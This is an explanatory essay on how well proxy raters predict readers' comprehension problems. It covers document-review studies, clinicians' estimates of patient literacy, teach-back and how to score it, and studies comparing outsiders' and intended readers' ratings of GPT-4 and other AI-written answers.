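The average reviewer found 7.5% of the confirmed problems in the leaflet, yet the group of 18 found 71%. Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If each of n reviewers has a probability p of finding a given problem, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

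P(found by the panel) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.075 and n = 18, the formula gives 1 − 0.925¹⁸, or about 75%, which is 21 of the 28 problems. The group found 20. For the 14 reviewers without a checklist, the formula predicts 19, and they found 16. We should expect some shortfall because the formula assumes that all problems are equally hard to spot. If some are easier, reviewers keep finding the same ones.

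Panels therefore benefit when reviewers find different problems, even though this disagreement makes each reviewer look unreliable. If all 18 reviewers had found the same two problems, they would have agreed perfectly but missed the other 26.

But the panel also listed 110 other problems. Elling and Lentz don't call these false alarms, because some may match complaints made by too few readers to count as confirmed. Still, someone would have to read all 130 items to find the 20 confirmed ones.

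Unconfirmed problems accumulate because there are only 28 confirmed problems to find, but reviewers can imagine an almost unlimited number of others. Counting repeats, the 18 reviewers made 224 detections, about 12 each. A reviewer working alone would therefore find about two confirmed problems and ten unconfirmed ones, or five unconfirmed for each confirmed. Later reviewers add fewer new problems. On the full list, 84 problems were each reported by only one reviewer, so removing an average reviewer would shorten the list by 4.7 problems. By the formula above, only about 0.6 of those would be confirmed, so with 18 reviewers, each new confirmed problem comes with about seven unconfirmed ones.

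If a developer kept only the problems that at least two reviewers named, 46 would remain. Even if those included all 20 confirmed problems, the other 26 would be unconfirmed. The result would probably be worse, because the formula implies that about ten of the confirmed problems were each named by only one reviewer, and the filter would remove them.

AI answers rarely get 18 reviewers. In the HealthBench data on physician disagreement, nearly every case had two graders. Two reviewers as good as these students would together find four of the 28 confirmed problems, or 14%. Physicians may be better than communication students at finding these problems, and a chatbot's answer is usually shorter than an 820-word leaflet, but two reviewers would have to be much better than these students to catch most of what confuses readers.

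### Why some studies report 80%

Elling and Lentz discuss other studies that reported far better predictions. Dieli (1986) and Nielsen (1994) both put the share of problems predicted at 80%. Renkema and Wijnstekers (1997) tested Renkema's checklist and found 88% in one sample of comments and 63% in another. Lentz and Pander Maat (1992) reported 100%.

Part of the explanation is that some studies score groups and others score individuals. Dieli reported results for a whole group. Ten reviewers who each find 15% of the problems would together find 80%, by the same formula as before. A group score of 80% and an individual score of 15% can therefore come from equally good reviewers.

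The studies also count hits differently. Dieli counted a hit whenever an expert underlined a passage that had given readers trouble, whatever the expert thought was wrong with it. A reviewer who underlined "hold tonight's dose" because it sounded too informal would get credit for predicting that patients would misread it and take the tablet. Renkema and Wijnstekers compared judgments about revisions based on the original problem lists, not the lists themselves, and they presented the percentages as an aside that needed further research.

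Renkema (2000) reported another result in the checklist's favor. Professional writers judged revisions based on the checklist better than those based on plus-minus comments. But the comments came from only four readers, and the writers were again experts judging a text on readers' behalf.

Nielsen's result concerns software interfaces. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, set out nine principles for reviewing them, such as preventing errors and giving good error messages, and wrote that these explain a very large proportion of the problems in interface designs. A reviewer can see that an error message is missing, but may not notice that a word is ambiguous if they already know what it means. Even so, earlier studies noted by Capra (2006) in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* found that interface reviewers also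 differ in which problems they detect and how severe they think those problems are.

The experts in the high-scoring studies also all used a checklist or a similar instrument. The leaflet experiment compared reviewers with and without a checklist and gave no evidence that using one helped, but it tested only one general-purpose checklist. Some of the instruments in the earlier studies were detailed guides to a particular kind of document, and a guide written for medicine leaflets could plausibly work better than 15 points meant for any text.

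Dieli's generous way of counting is more reasonable for ratings than for revision. A rater may score a sentence's clarity well enough just by sensing that something is wrong with it, but a writer needs to know what readers will misunderstand in order to fix it.

*Reader-focused text evaluation* (1997), a review of methods for testing texts on readers, distinguishes between finding a text's problems, verifying its quality and helping someone choose between versions. The Dutch reviewers were looking for problems, while people who rate AI answers mostly verify or choose. If a reviewer misses 26 of 28 problems, it is hard to trust them when they say a text is clear enough. But the same reviewer might still notice which of two leaflets is clearer, perhaps because the worse one has so many problems that they would notice a few. Elling and Lentz did not test this, because they didn't ask any of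 their reviewers to choose between texts.

### Judging a problem that someone else has found

A rubric may name a problem in advance, such as an unexplained abbreviation, so that the rater only has to judge how much it matters. Lentz and De Jong (2005) studied this kind of judgment separately in *Anticipating reader problems*. They gave experts a set of reader problems and asked them to judge how likely and how severe each one was, and to explain why. From the answers, they identified six mental shortcuts that can keep experts from focusing on readers. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that experts can overlook a problem, or notice it and wrongly decide that readers will cope.

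This second kind of failure makes it harder to interpret the last part of the leaflet study. Elling and Lentz wondered whether the unconfirmed detections might still be worth fixing, so they showed 34 that at least two reviewers had named to four members of the university's language department. The four rated how plausible and serious each problem was and whether it called for a revision. The detections averaged between 4.1 and 4.7 on a combined scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers concluded that the detections were probably not valuable enough.

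However, this conclusion relies on experts' judgment of what will trouble readers, and the rest of the study gives reason to doubt that judgment. The four judges also did not agree closely. Their reliability on plausibility was 0.52, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.64 when the researchers dropped one of them. Some of the 110 unconfirmed problems may well be real, even though neither the readers' comments nor the comprehension test revealed them.

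### Training on transcripts of confused readers

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that gave writers typed transcripts of real readers having difficulty. Karen Schriver had noticed that some writers at a design center at Carnegie Mellon University seemed better at planning texts than people with years of editing experience. These writers had spent a long time watching readers struggle with documents. *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?* (Schriver, 1994) tested whether other writers could learn the same skill from the transcripts.

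Her participants were 117 college students in ten professional writing classes. In five of the classes, 43 students worked through ten lessons. Each lesson started with a badly written page about using the university's computers. Students marked what they thought would trouble a beginner and wrote a sentence about each problem. Then they read the transcript of a beginner thinking aloud while reading the same page and looked for problems they had missed. In one transcript, the beginner reads "text in a human language" and wonders what other kind there could be. The teachers did not discuss the answers or tell students how well they were doing.

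The 74 students in the other five classes learned about audiences through more common methods, such as role playing, audience-analysis guides and critiques of each other's papers. Their teachers gave them detailed feedback on how well their papers met readers' needs.

All the students predicted where freshmen would have trouble with short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek*, three before the lessons and three after. To find the real problems, Schriver had 30 freshmen think aloud over all six articles. She counted a problem if at least three of them had it at the same place. One freshman, for example, could not tell whether the "miniature nuclear furnace" in an article about artificial hearts was a metaphor.

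Students who had read the transcripts raised their average number of correct predictions from 3.25 to 5.25, a gain of 62%. The average in the other classes fell from 3.04 to 2.46, which could be due to chance. The skill carried over from computer instructions to science journalism, so the students had not just memorized what confuses people about computers.

A gain in hits is not enough to show better judgment, because anyone can find every problem by marking every sentence. Schriver therefore compared the hit rate (the share of troublesome passages that a writer marks) with the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless passages that the writer marks). Signal detection theory, which deals with telling real signals from noise, commonly combines the two as

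d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, suppose one reviewer marks 30% of the troublesome passages and 10% of the harmless ones, while another marks 60% and 30%. The second reviewer catches twice as many problems, but d′ is nearly the same for both, at 0.76 and 0.78. The second is merely readier to mark things.

Schriver found, using signal detection analysis, that the students who read transcripts became better at telling real problems from harmless passages, and improved more than the other students. They also made 57% more diagnoses per article (7.4, up from 4.7). Their correct predictions rose only slightly more steeply, so the share of their diagnoses that were correct probably changed little. A steady share would still be an improvement, because people who mark more usually have to include weaker guesses.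 But an editor using their comments would have had to discard about as many false alarms for each real problem as before.

Nearly all the additional diagnoses concerned material missing from the text, such as an example or a link between two ideas. Diagnoses of this kind rose from 0.8 to 3.8 per article, while diagnoses of faults in the existing words stayed at about 3.7. This change is useful for a proxy rater because experts can fill gaps from their own knowledge without noticing them.

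The transcripts may not explain all of the improvement. The lessons had the same format as the test, so those students had practiced predicting and describing problems ten times, while the other classes had done different exercises. A fairer comparison would have included a group that made the same ten sets of predictions without seeing transcripts. The writers, who were juniors and seniors, were also only a few years ahead of the freshmen whose reactions they predicted.

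Still, the result fits Tullis and Feder's idea that people predict others badly because they lack good cues. A transcript shows the sentence where a particular reader got stuck, while a general checklist contains no information about the readers.

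## Clinicians' estimates of patient understanding, and teach-back

Unlike the Dutch text reviewers, clinicians meet the people they are judging. A physician can hear a patient describe her symptoms and notice when she looks confused. If proxy raters misjudge because they lack cues about the reader, a clinician who has just talked with the patient should do much better. Researchers have tested this by asking clinicians for an estimate after a visit and comparing it with the patient's own result.

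Most of these studies concern *health literacy*, the ability to find, understand and use health information. Estimating a patient's literacy is different from predicting whether she will understand a particular text, since even good readers can misread "hold", and a clear instruction can help a poor reader know what to do. But anyone who rates a text for patients has to assume something about how well they read.

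### Estimates of how well patients read

*The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed seven such studies, six from the United States and one from Belgium. In the oldest, by Bass and colleagues (2002), 45 resident physicians said whether they thought each patient had a literacy problem, and the patients took a short test of reading health-related words.

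Studies of this kind often report agreement as kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappas for Bass's residents and for the family physicians in the table can be calculated from the patient counts in the review.

| Clinicians and patients | Yardstick | Patients with low literacy | Patients the clinicians judged low | Kappa |
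|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital residents, 182 patients (2002) | Word-reading test | 41% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Family physicians in training, 140 patients (2006) | Reading test | 24% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Physicians in women's health, 68 patients (2006) | Word-reading test | 35% | 41% | 0.43 |
| Physicians at a veterans' clinic, 100 patients (2007) | Word-reading test | 62% | 26% | 0.19 |
| Cardiac nurses, 65 patients (2013) | Skills test | 78% | 32% | 0.09 |
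| Hospital residents, 38 patients (2019) | Skills test | 45% | 34% | 0.13 |
| Belgian general practitioners, 1,375 patients (2019) | Self-report | 36% | 10% | 0.03 |

Five of the seven groups underestimated how many patients had low literacy, some of them by a lot. The other two slightly overestimated it. So the errors were usually optimistic, as experiments on the curse of knowledge would lead us to expect.

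In their review, Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt report that clinicians overestimated 22% to 58% of patients and underestimated 5% to 29%. These ranges are hard to use. The 58% is ten of the 17 patients with low scores in one small study, while the 22% is a share of all patients in another. The 22% must also be too low. It comes from the cardiac nurses, who put 68% of patients in the top category although only 22% scored in it, so they overestimated at least 46%. By the same reasoning, the physicians at the veterans' clinic overestimated at least 36 of their 100 patients, not 25 as the review reports.

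The two studies with a kappa of about 0.2 and full counts show how differently clinicians can go wrong while agreeing with the test equally well. Bass's residents noticed only 15 of the 74 patients with low scores, but they rarely suspected anyone else (3 of 108). Their suspicions were usually right. They just had too few of them, which is an error of level. The family physicians noticed 16 of 34 patients with low scores and wrongly suspected 26 of the other 106. They had the overall number about right and often picked the wrong people. On d′, the measure of how well someone tells real problems from harmless cases, the residents come out ahead at about 1.1 against 0.6, even though they missed 80% of the poor readers. (With only three false alarms, the 1.1 is a rough figure.)

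The Belgian general practitioners placed 61% of patients in the correct one of three categories. Because 64% of the patients were in the top category, a doctor who put everyone there would have been right more often. The doctors underestimated patients they had known for over ten years less often than newer ones, but familiarity hadn't given them an accurate picture of patients in general.

Clinicians may misjudge patients' understanding partly because conversation gives them little evidence of how well a patient reads. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt point out that someone can talk fluently and still do badly on a test of written words. They also thought the studies they reviewed were rather weak overall, but did not formally assess study quality.

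Clinicians can also underestimate one of a patient's skills and overestimate another. For *Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals’ Estimations of Health Literacy and Numeracy of Patients*, Allen, Ghoora and colleagues (2024) asked surgeons, nurses and dieticians at a London weight-loss surgery clinic to estimate their patients' skill with words and with numbers separately. The 31 patients picked out real medical words from a list that included invented ones, and answered six numerical questions, including one about working out a food's carbohydrate content from its label.

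The staff made 36 estimates of each skill. On words, they chose the correct one of three categories 22 times, and ten of the 14 wrong estimates were too low. On numbers, they had to estimate a score from 0 to 6 and were right five times (13.9%), about as often as if they had guessed at random. Of the 31 wrong estimates, 23 were too high. Only six patients had managed the food label, and seven had scored zero.

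This small study at one clinic suggests that lowering clinicians' estimates by a fixed amount may not be a reliable correction. Here, it would have made the estimates more accurate for numbers but less accurate for words. A clinician with the same tendencies who rated a chatbot's answer could worry unnecessarily about the word "anemia" and see no problem with "a 2% risk over five years".

### When the yardstick is the patient's own opinion

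Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt describe patients' results in all seven studies as self-reports, although six of the studies relied mainly on tests. The Belgian patients did report on themselves, by saying how easy or difficult they found various tasks. If a doctor judges that a patient copes well with health information and the patient says she doesn't, the doctor may be wrong, or the patient may be underrating herself.

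The same uncertainty affects *Patients’ Health Literacy in Rehabilitation* (Voigt-Barbarowicz, Dietz and colleagues, 2022). At an orthopedic rehabilitation center in Germany, patients filled in a questionnaire about their own health literacy, and 32 staff members answered parts of it on their behalf. The study compared the two sets of answers for 278 patients. One scale, from 1 to 5, measured whether patients understand health information well enough to know what to do. Average staff ratings ranged from 4.0 among social workers to 4.4 among nurses, while patients' average rating of themselves was no higher than 3.84. Agreement on individual patients was modest, with a coefficient of 0.44 for physicians and 0.56 for social workers.

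Staff were therefore more optimistic than patients, but nobody tested the patients, so we can't tell who was closer to the truth. The two groups may also have interpreted the questions differently. Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt's review describes interviews by Hawkins and colleagues (2017) in which patients and clinicians who had given different answers on this questionnaire turned out to have understood some of its items differently.

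### Estimates of what one patient understood

Rating an answer for a patient is closer to judging whether she understood a particular explanation. *Patients' and physicians' disagreement on patients' understanding of clinical cancer trial information* (Dellson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2019) studied this with 46 Swedish cancer patients and the 17 physicians who had just invited them to join a clinical trial and explained it to them. Patient and physician then responded separately to seven matching statements, such as "I understood the oral information completely" and "The patient understood the oral information completely". The patients also took a 12-question test on how clinical trials work. The study therefore has the physicians' predictions, the patients' perceived understanding and their test scores.

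This time, the physicians were less optimistic than the patients on all seven statements, though on two of them the difference could be due to chance. For the spoken explanation, 83% of patients fully agreed that they had understood everything, while physicians fully agreed for 57% of patients. Dellson and colleagues suggest that physicians know which details they left out and patients don't, so knowing more can apparently lower an expert's estimate as well as raise it.

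Neither the patients' ratings nor the physicians' correlated with the test scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the median score was 11 out of 12, which left little variation to predict, and the test covered research in general while the ratings were about one trial.

Three of the test questions did match one of the statements, because they asked about the purpose of such trials. Patients who misjudged themselves here were mostly overconfident. Physicians showed no clear tendency to overestimate or underestimate, so their ratings were more accurate in total than the patients' own. But the physicians' ratings matched the test result for only 22 patients, about as many as a coin toss would, while the patients' own ratings matched for 27. The physicians seem to have known roughly how many patients had understood, but not which ones.

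Dellson and colleagues found only one earlier study that made the same three-way comparison. Joffe and colleagues (2001) reported in that study that physicians' and patients' ratings were both only weakly related to patients' knowledge. Dellson and colleagues also cite Olson and Windish (2010), who found that physicians overestimated what hospital patients knew. A physician's estimate of what a particular patient knows is therefore probably somewhat informative, but it isn't accurate enough to replace asking the patient.

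### Whether patients know what they have misunderstood

The easiest way to check a patient's understanding is to ask whether everything is clear. *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (Engel et al., 2009) tested how reliable the answer is. The researchers interviewed 140 emergency patients or their caregivers after discharge about the diagnosis and its cause, the care received, the care needed at home, and the reasons to come back. People first rated how well they understood each topic and then said what they knew about it, and the researchers compared what they said with the medical record.

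Of the people interviewed, 78% had an incomplete understanding of at least one topic, and 51% of two or more. They had reported difficulty in only 20% of the cases where their understanding was incomplete. The people who read medicine leaflets in Pander Maat and Lentz's study were similarly unaware of most of their mistakes.

The 78% includes every patient who fell short on at least one of four topics, and anything less than complete agreement with the record counted as falling short. Together, the 78% and the 51% imply that patients fell short on between 32% and 58% of all the individual topics. That is still a lot, but patients may have understood more than half of what they heard.

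Care at home accounted for 34% of the errors, and the diagnosis and its cause for only 15%. In a follow-up study by Engel's group, summarized by MDedge, severe gaps were similarly more common for follow-up care (18.4%) than for the diagnosis or medication (3.2% each). A patient may correctly feel that she understands what is wrong with her, and assume from this that she understands the instructions too.

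Kreps (2018), in *Promoting patient comprehension of relevant health information*, notes that patients who know they are confused may still claim to understand because they are embarrassed or want to appear competent. He was commenting on a study that asked emergency patients how well they understood their care plans but didn't check whether they were right. He suggested asking patients to explain the plan and comparing their explanation with the actual plan, which would use the clinical technique called teach-back as a research measure.

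### Teach-back step by step

In *teach-back*, a clinician asks a person to restate information in their own words, corrects what they got wrong and asks again. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) requires this repetition in its definition, so a single question at the end of a visit doesn't qualify. For a physical skill, such as drawing up a dose in a syringe, the person demonstrates it instead.

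A nurse first gives the patient on warfarin a small amount of information, such as "Your blood test was a bit high, so hold tonight's dose and call us in the morning." She then asks the patient to restate it, taking the blame for any confusion in advance, "I want to be sure I explained that properly. What are you going to do with your tablets tonight?"

"I'll keep to my usual dose," says the patient, "and ring you tomorrow."

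The nurse now knows which word the patient misunderstood. Repeating the sentence more slowly would not help, so she replaces that word and says, "I put that badly. I meant skip it. Don't take any warfarin tonight." Then she checks again by asking, "So what will you do this evening?" The patient says that she won't take a tablet and will phone in the morning. The nurse waits for this answer before moving on to what the patient should do if she notices any bleeding.

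The nurse asks about tonight's tablets rather than the instruction because the patient would have answered yes to "Is that clear?" and meant it. The patient has to use her own words because "I'll hold tonight's dose" would have repeated the instruction without showing what she took it to mean.

Egenberg and Lie interviewed fifteen teachers of clinical communication for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* (2025). The teachers also recommended giving information in small portions and checking often that patients understand it. They listed clinicians' wrong estimates of what patients understand among the problems these checks should solve.

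### How often clinicians check

Clinicians rarely check what patients have understood. *Closing the loop* (Schillinger, Piette and colleagues, 2003) analyzed audiotapes of visits between 38 physicians and 74 patients at a public hospital. All the patients had diabetes and low health literacy, so checking should have been especially useful. The physicians checked whether the patient had recalled or understood something new in 12 of 61 visits (20%) and for 15 of 124 new concepts (12%). These counts are generous because, according to UCSF's *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), some of the physicians asked for a restatement, while others only asked the patient to respond to the new information.

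Patients whose physicians checked their understanding were more likely to have their blood sugar under control. After adjustment for other differences, their odds of good control were 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 2 to 111). With an interval that wide and only a dozen visits that included checking, the size of any benefit is very uncertain. The study also doesn't establish that checking was the cause, because physicians may check more often with patients who are already engaged in their treatment. It is much stronger evidence that physicians seldom check than that checking controls diabetes. The study also found that checking did not require longer visits.

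*How doctors make themselves understood in primary care consultations* (Byrne, Whitaker and Black, 2021) found that English general practitioners used teach-back in three of 80 filmed consultations. The doctors used a caring tone of voice in 91% of the consultations. They used plain language in 75% of consultations in less deprived areas but only 35% in more deprived areas, where patients presumably needed it more.

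Clinicians also misjudge how often they check patients' understanding. The review *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study of medical residents who believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time, so the habit can be taught, at least in the short run. Hospital staff in the study *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* sometimes found the technique unnatural, which could make them insecure about using it.

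Almost all of this evidence concerns physicians. In *Literacy, Health Communication and Diabetes Disparities*, Schillinger cautioned an audience that he had not studied nurses, pharmacists or health educators, who may well check patients' understanding more often.

### Effects on recall, adherence and readmission

Earlier reviews concluded with fair confidence that teach-back works. One, *The effectiveness of the teach back method on adherence*, found better knowledge of the disease and better adherence to treatment among people with chronic illnesses, a positive but inconsistent trend for hospital readmissions, and little evidence that patients retained what they had learned. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, accepted that the method improves knowledge and self-care and studied how to get hospitals to adopt it.

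The newest syntheses provide less certain evidence that teach-back improves patients' knowledge, even though knowledge is its most direct target. Şenol and colleagues report that Vick and colleagues (2026) pooled randomized trials and found no consistent effect on knowledge. The pooled trials did show improvements in patients' confidence and adherence to health advice, but the certainty of this evidence was low to very low.

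Rosa, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, seem to contradict this. They reviewed 18 studies, mostly of heart failure, and found the most consistent improvements in knowledge, self-care and adherence, with mixed results for readmissions. But only five of the studies were randomized trials, and some were projects in which a hospital introduced teach-back and tracked the results. Hospitals that do this often change other things at the same time. In one such study, readmissions within 30 days fell by 37% after a rural service introduced a care plan that included teach-back. In another, by White and colleagues, patients with heart failure retained more knowledge but did not have significantly fewer readmissions. The pooled trials are stronger evidence of teach-back's effect on knowledge.

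Randomized trials have also combined teach-back with other teaching methods, which makes its own effect hard to isolate. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine trials, with 1,299 participants, in which parents or other caregivers learned to look after a child's health. The best evidence, of moderate certainty, was that the programs helped caregivers give the correct dose of medicine, but the successful programs also included aids such as picture-based instructions, a demonstration or a standard syringe, any of which could explain the result. Chen and colleagues (2018) came closest to isolating teach-back. All 85 caregivers in their trial received advice with visual aids on how much toothpaste to use for a young child, and about half also did teach-back. The amounts they squeezed out afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

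In a trial of children with diabetes, average blood sugar over the preceding months, measured as HbA1c, fell from 8.5% to 5.6% in the teach-back group. It fell by the same amount in a group that received multimedia lessons without teach-back, and Şenol and colleagues doubt that a few lessons could have such a large effect in either group. They judged none of the main results in the nine trials to be at low risk of bias.

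These results are about whether teach-back improves what patients know and do later, so they matter less to someone who wants to rate texts. A restatement could be an excellent measure of what a patient has just understood even if correcting it had no lasting benefit.

### The first attempt and the corrected one

Teach-back changes a patient's understanding as well as measuring it, so only the first answer, given before any correction, shows how well the original explanation worked. When the patient on warfarin said that she would keep to her usual dose, her answer showed what she had understood from the nurse's sentence alone. Her second answer also reflected the correction.

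Suppose 100 patients read the same instruction, 60 restate it correctly at the first attempt, and 96 can do so after correction. The instruction should score 60%. A clinic could truthfully report that 96% of its patients left knowing what to do, but a developer who used that figure to rate the text would keep an instruction that misleads 40% of its readers. In the study of residents, all but two of 78 patients confirmed their medication and discharge plan after teach-back, but this result doesn't show how clear the residents' first explanations were.

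Correcting a patient on one point can also affect how well she understands the next. A patient who has just learned that she misread "hold" will probably listen more carefully to the advice about bleeding. This is welcome in a clinic but biases the results of a study, so researchers should collect restatements of every point before correcting any, and then correct any misunderstandings before the patient goes home.

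Teach-back also changes how clinicians explain things the first time, Darren DeWalt, a physician who co-wrote a US government toolkit on health literacy, told American Medical News (2012). If he is right, researchers who collect first explanations from clinicians who expect to use teach-back will overestimate how clear ordinary explanations are. This doesn't apply to a written answer, which stays the same whether or not anyone checks readers' understanding afterwards.

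Readers can also change their behavior. People who know they will have to explain a text probably read it more carefully than they would at home, so even an uncontaminated first attempt may make the text seem clearer than it is. Teach-back can also underestimate understanding if a patient understands a point but forgets to mention it, or forgets it within a few minutes. Şenol and colleagues stress that teach-back is not meant to test memory. Leaving the text in front of the reader and asking about each point separately would prevent most of these underestimates.

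### Marking a restatement

In ordinary teach-back, the person who gave the explanation also judges the patient's answer. The nurse knows what she meant by "hold", so if the patient says "I'll hold it", she is likely to take the answer as correct. Someone who knew less about the intended message might ask what the patient means. The curse of knowledge can therefore also affect how answers are judged, although it has less effect when patients have to describe an action.

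Researchers have used different answer keys to score patients' understanding. Engel and colleagues compared patients' accounts with the medical record, but the record may not match what staff told the patient. Musso, Perret and Sanders, in *Patients' comprehension of their emergency department encounter*, used physicians as observers and found that emergency physicians often did not tell patients about test results and diagnoses. If nobody told a patient her diagnosis, she would fail that part of the test however well she listened. Still, many patients also failed to understand information they did receive, and 65.9% showed less than "good" understanding in at least one area.

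Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic (2024), in *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, scored patients' answers against their clinicians' answers. They asked both groups about six things: the diagnosis, new medications, care at home, how long the illness would last, reasons to return, and follow-up. Each patient's answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Sheikh, Brezar and colleagues (2018), in *Patient understanding of discharge instructions in the emergency department*, watched physicians give instructions to 100 patients before surveying the patients, so they knew firsthand what each patient had been told.

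A written answer avoids some of these difficulties because everyone can see what it says. But the key still has to list what the reader should do, in words other than the answer's own. For the warfarin message, a usable key would have two entries: the patient takes no tablet tonight, and she calls the clinic in the morning. If the first entry were "holds tonight's dose", two markers could agree to pass a patient who repeated that phrase without understanding it, then went home and took her tablet.

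A total score can hide the error that matters most. On a six-point scale like Russell's, a patient who gets only her new medicine wrong scores five, and so does one who gets only the length of her illness wrong, even though only the first mistake could put a patient in danger. Reporting each item separately avoids this problem and shows the writer which sentence to change.

There is much less evidence on how well markers agree than there is on patients. Two of Engel's researchers independently scored each interview on a five-level scale, from no agreement with the record to complete agreement, and settled their differences by discussion. The discussion probably improved the final scores, but those scores don't show how far apart the two markers were initially. Byrne and colleagues had a second person score nine of their 80 consultations and did not calculate a reliability coefficient. They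 were also marking whether doctors used teach-back, which is easier than marking whether a patient's answer is correct.

Markers presumably disagree most about partial answers. A patient who says "I'll leave the tablet tonight and see how I feel in the morning" has understood the urgent part but missed the instruction to phone. One marker might give her half a point for the whole message and another might give her nothing. A key with a separate entry for each instruction leaves little room for disagreement. The remaining disagreements are worth counting before anyone discusses them, on a sample of restatements that both markers have scored without knowing which version of the text the patient had read.

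## Ratings of AI output by outsiders and by the people addressed

Few studies of AI output ask readers to restate what they have read. More often, researchers compare ratings from outsiders with ratings from the intended readers, or from people much like them. When the two groups disagree about how clear a text is, the intended readers may be wrong, because people often overrate their own understanding. But they are the best judges of whether an answer satisfied them or told them something new.

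### Explanations for three levels of schooling

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could fit an explanation to its reader's education. They assembled 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. GPT-4 explained each one three times, for readers with an elementary school education, a high school education, and a doctorate in the subject.

Crowdworkers, acting as educators, then read a question and one explanation and chose the level of schooling that the explanation suited best. They did not know which reader GPT-4 had been writing for. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority choice counted. Across 400 questions, that choice matched the intended level for only about 50% of GPT-4's explanations.

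For comparison, the researchers collected explanations by hand for 40 questions. They took the simplest from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for easy explanations. The high school versions came from blogs and general web pages, and the graduate versions from journals and research papers. The crowdworkers placed 79% of these at the intended level.

Each of the three levels had the same number of explanations, so a third would match by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance matches, is 0.25 for GPT-4's explanations and 0.69 for the hand-collected ones.

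The hand-collected set helps show whether GPT-4 had failed to write for three kinds of reader or the crowdworkers had failed to notice that it had. The crowdworkers succeeded with that set, which suggests that much of the problem was in GPT-4's writing. They judged most of its explanations to be at a high school level, and readability formulas also gave the three versions similar scores. But the hand-collected set was probably an easier test, because a journal passage differs from a Reddit post in tone as well as difficulty, whereas the researchers had told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental wording.

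The crowdworkers' comments suggest that they relied heavily on vocabulary. They rated one explanation of why the brain is folded as graduate level, although GPT-4 had written it for high school readers, and one of them pointed to the word "gyri". They rated an explanation of blood types as high school level rather than elementary, partly because it mentioned antigens. The explanation did say what antigens are, so a reader who had never met the word might have understood it, but nobody asked such a reader.

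The questions may also have influenced the crowdworkers. When GPT-4's explanations for older readers looked like elementary school material, the questions tended to resemble those on Explain Like I'm Five. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 oversimplifies when people usually answer that kind of question simply. But the crowdworkers also saw the questions, and a childlike question could make an ordinary explanation look childish.

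### What learners got from the approved explanations

Joshi and colleagues next recruited learners: adults with no formal qualifications, adults aged 18 to 24 who had finished high school, and adults with graduate degrees in psychology or, for the physics group, any natural science. The learners saw explanations for 40 questions. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that the crowdworkers, acting as proxy raters, had already placed at the intended level.

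Each learner started with one of the three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether it introduced a concept they hadn't known. If it didn't, they moved up a level. If it did, they said whether the concept connected with something they already knew. If it connected, the explanation counted as informative, and if not, the learner moved down a level. Five people from each group worked through each question, which gave 200 responses per group.

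Physics graduates found an explanation that was both informative and written for their level for only 19% of questions. GPT-4's explanations told learners without qualifications and high school graduates something new at similar rates, but did so clearly less often for people with graduate degrees. The hand-collected explanations did better than GPT-4's in every group and were about a fifth more informative on average.

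The procedure explains part of the drop from universal approval by proxy raters to 19%. Joshi and colleagues kept only questions that crowdworkers thought they could answer with some outside help, so few of them would challenge a physicist. An explanation can also suit a graduate's reading level without telling them anything new. One psychology graduate who reached the most advanced explanation of why we sleep called it common knowledge.

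The stopping rule also lowered the figure. A physicist who learned something from a simpler version stopped there and never saw the graduate version, so the response counted as a mismatch. A learner without qualifications found out from the high school version which acids are in acid rain. This was hardly a failure, but the response counted as informative and not matched.

The crowdworkers judged whom an explanation seemed to be for, while the learners judged whether it taught them anything. Developers therefore cannot use the crowdworkers' ratings to find out whether an explanation teaches its readers anything. Still, the hand-collected explanations did better under the same stopping rule and demand for novelty, so GPT-4's graduate versions probably did lack substance.

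Learners saw only approved explanations, so we don't know whether the crowdworkers' approval was a useful filter. It was if the explanations they rejected would have reached only 5% with physicists, but not if those would also have reached 19%.

The learners' answers are also self-reports, and the learners weren't tested on what they had learned. The learners without qualifications had each completed at least 1,000 online tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more, so they probably read better than most people with as little schooling. The educators were crowdworkers with a high school education or more, and actual teachers might have judged better. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about current models, but crowdworkers and learners were judging different things regardless of the model.

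### Clinicians and laypeople on the same medical answers

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared AI and clinician replies to 59 messages that patients had sent through their electronic health records. Six clinicians scored the replies for information quality and empathy. Thirty laypeople from a Stanford research registry rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5, and three of them judged each reply. On average, the laypeople rated the AI replies 3.96 and the clinicians' replies 3.05.

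Kim and colleagues concluded that laypeople's satisfaction did not necessarily follow clinicians' judgments. Their example is that clinicians scored the AI's endocrinology replies highest, while laypeople were most satisfied with its cardiology replies. But the laypeople's averages were 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19. The difference of 0.09 has a standard error of √(0.14² + 0.19²), or about 0.24, so the laypeople might well have agreed with the clinicians in a larger sample.

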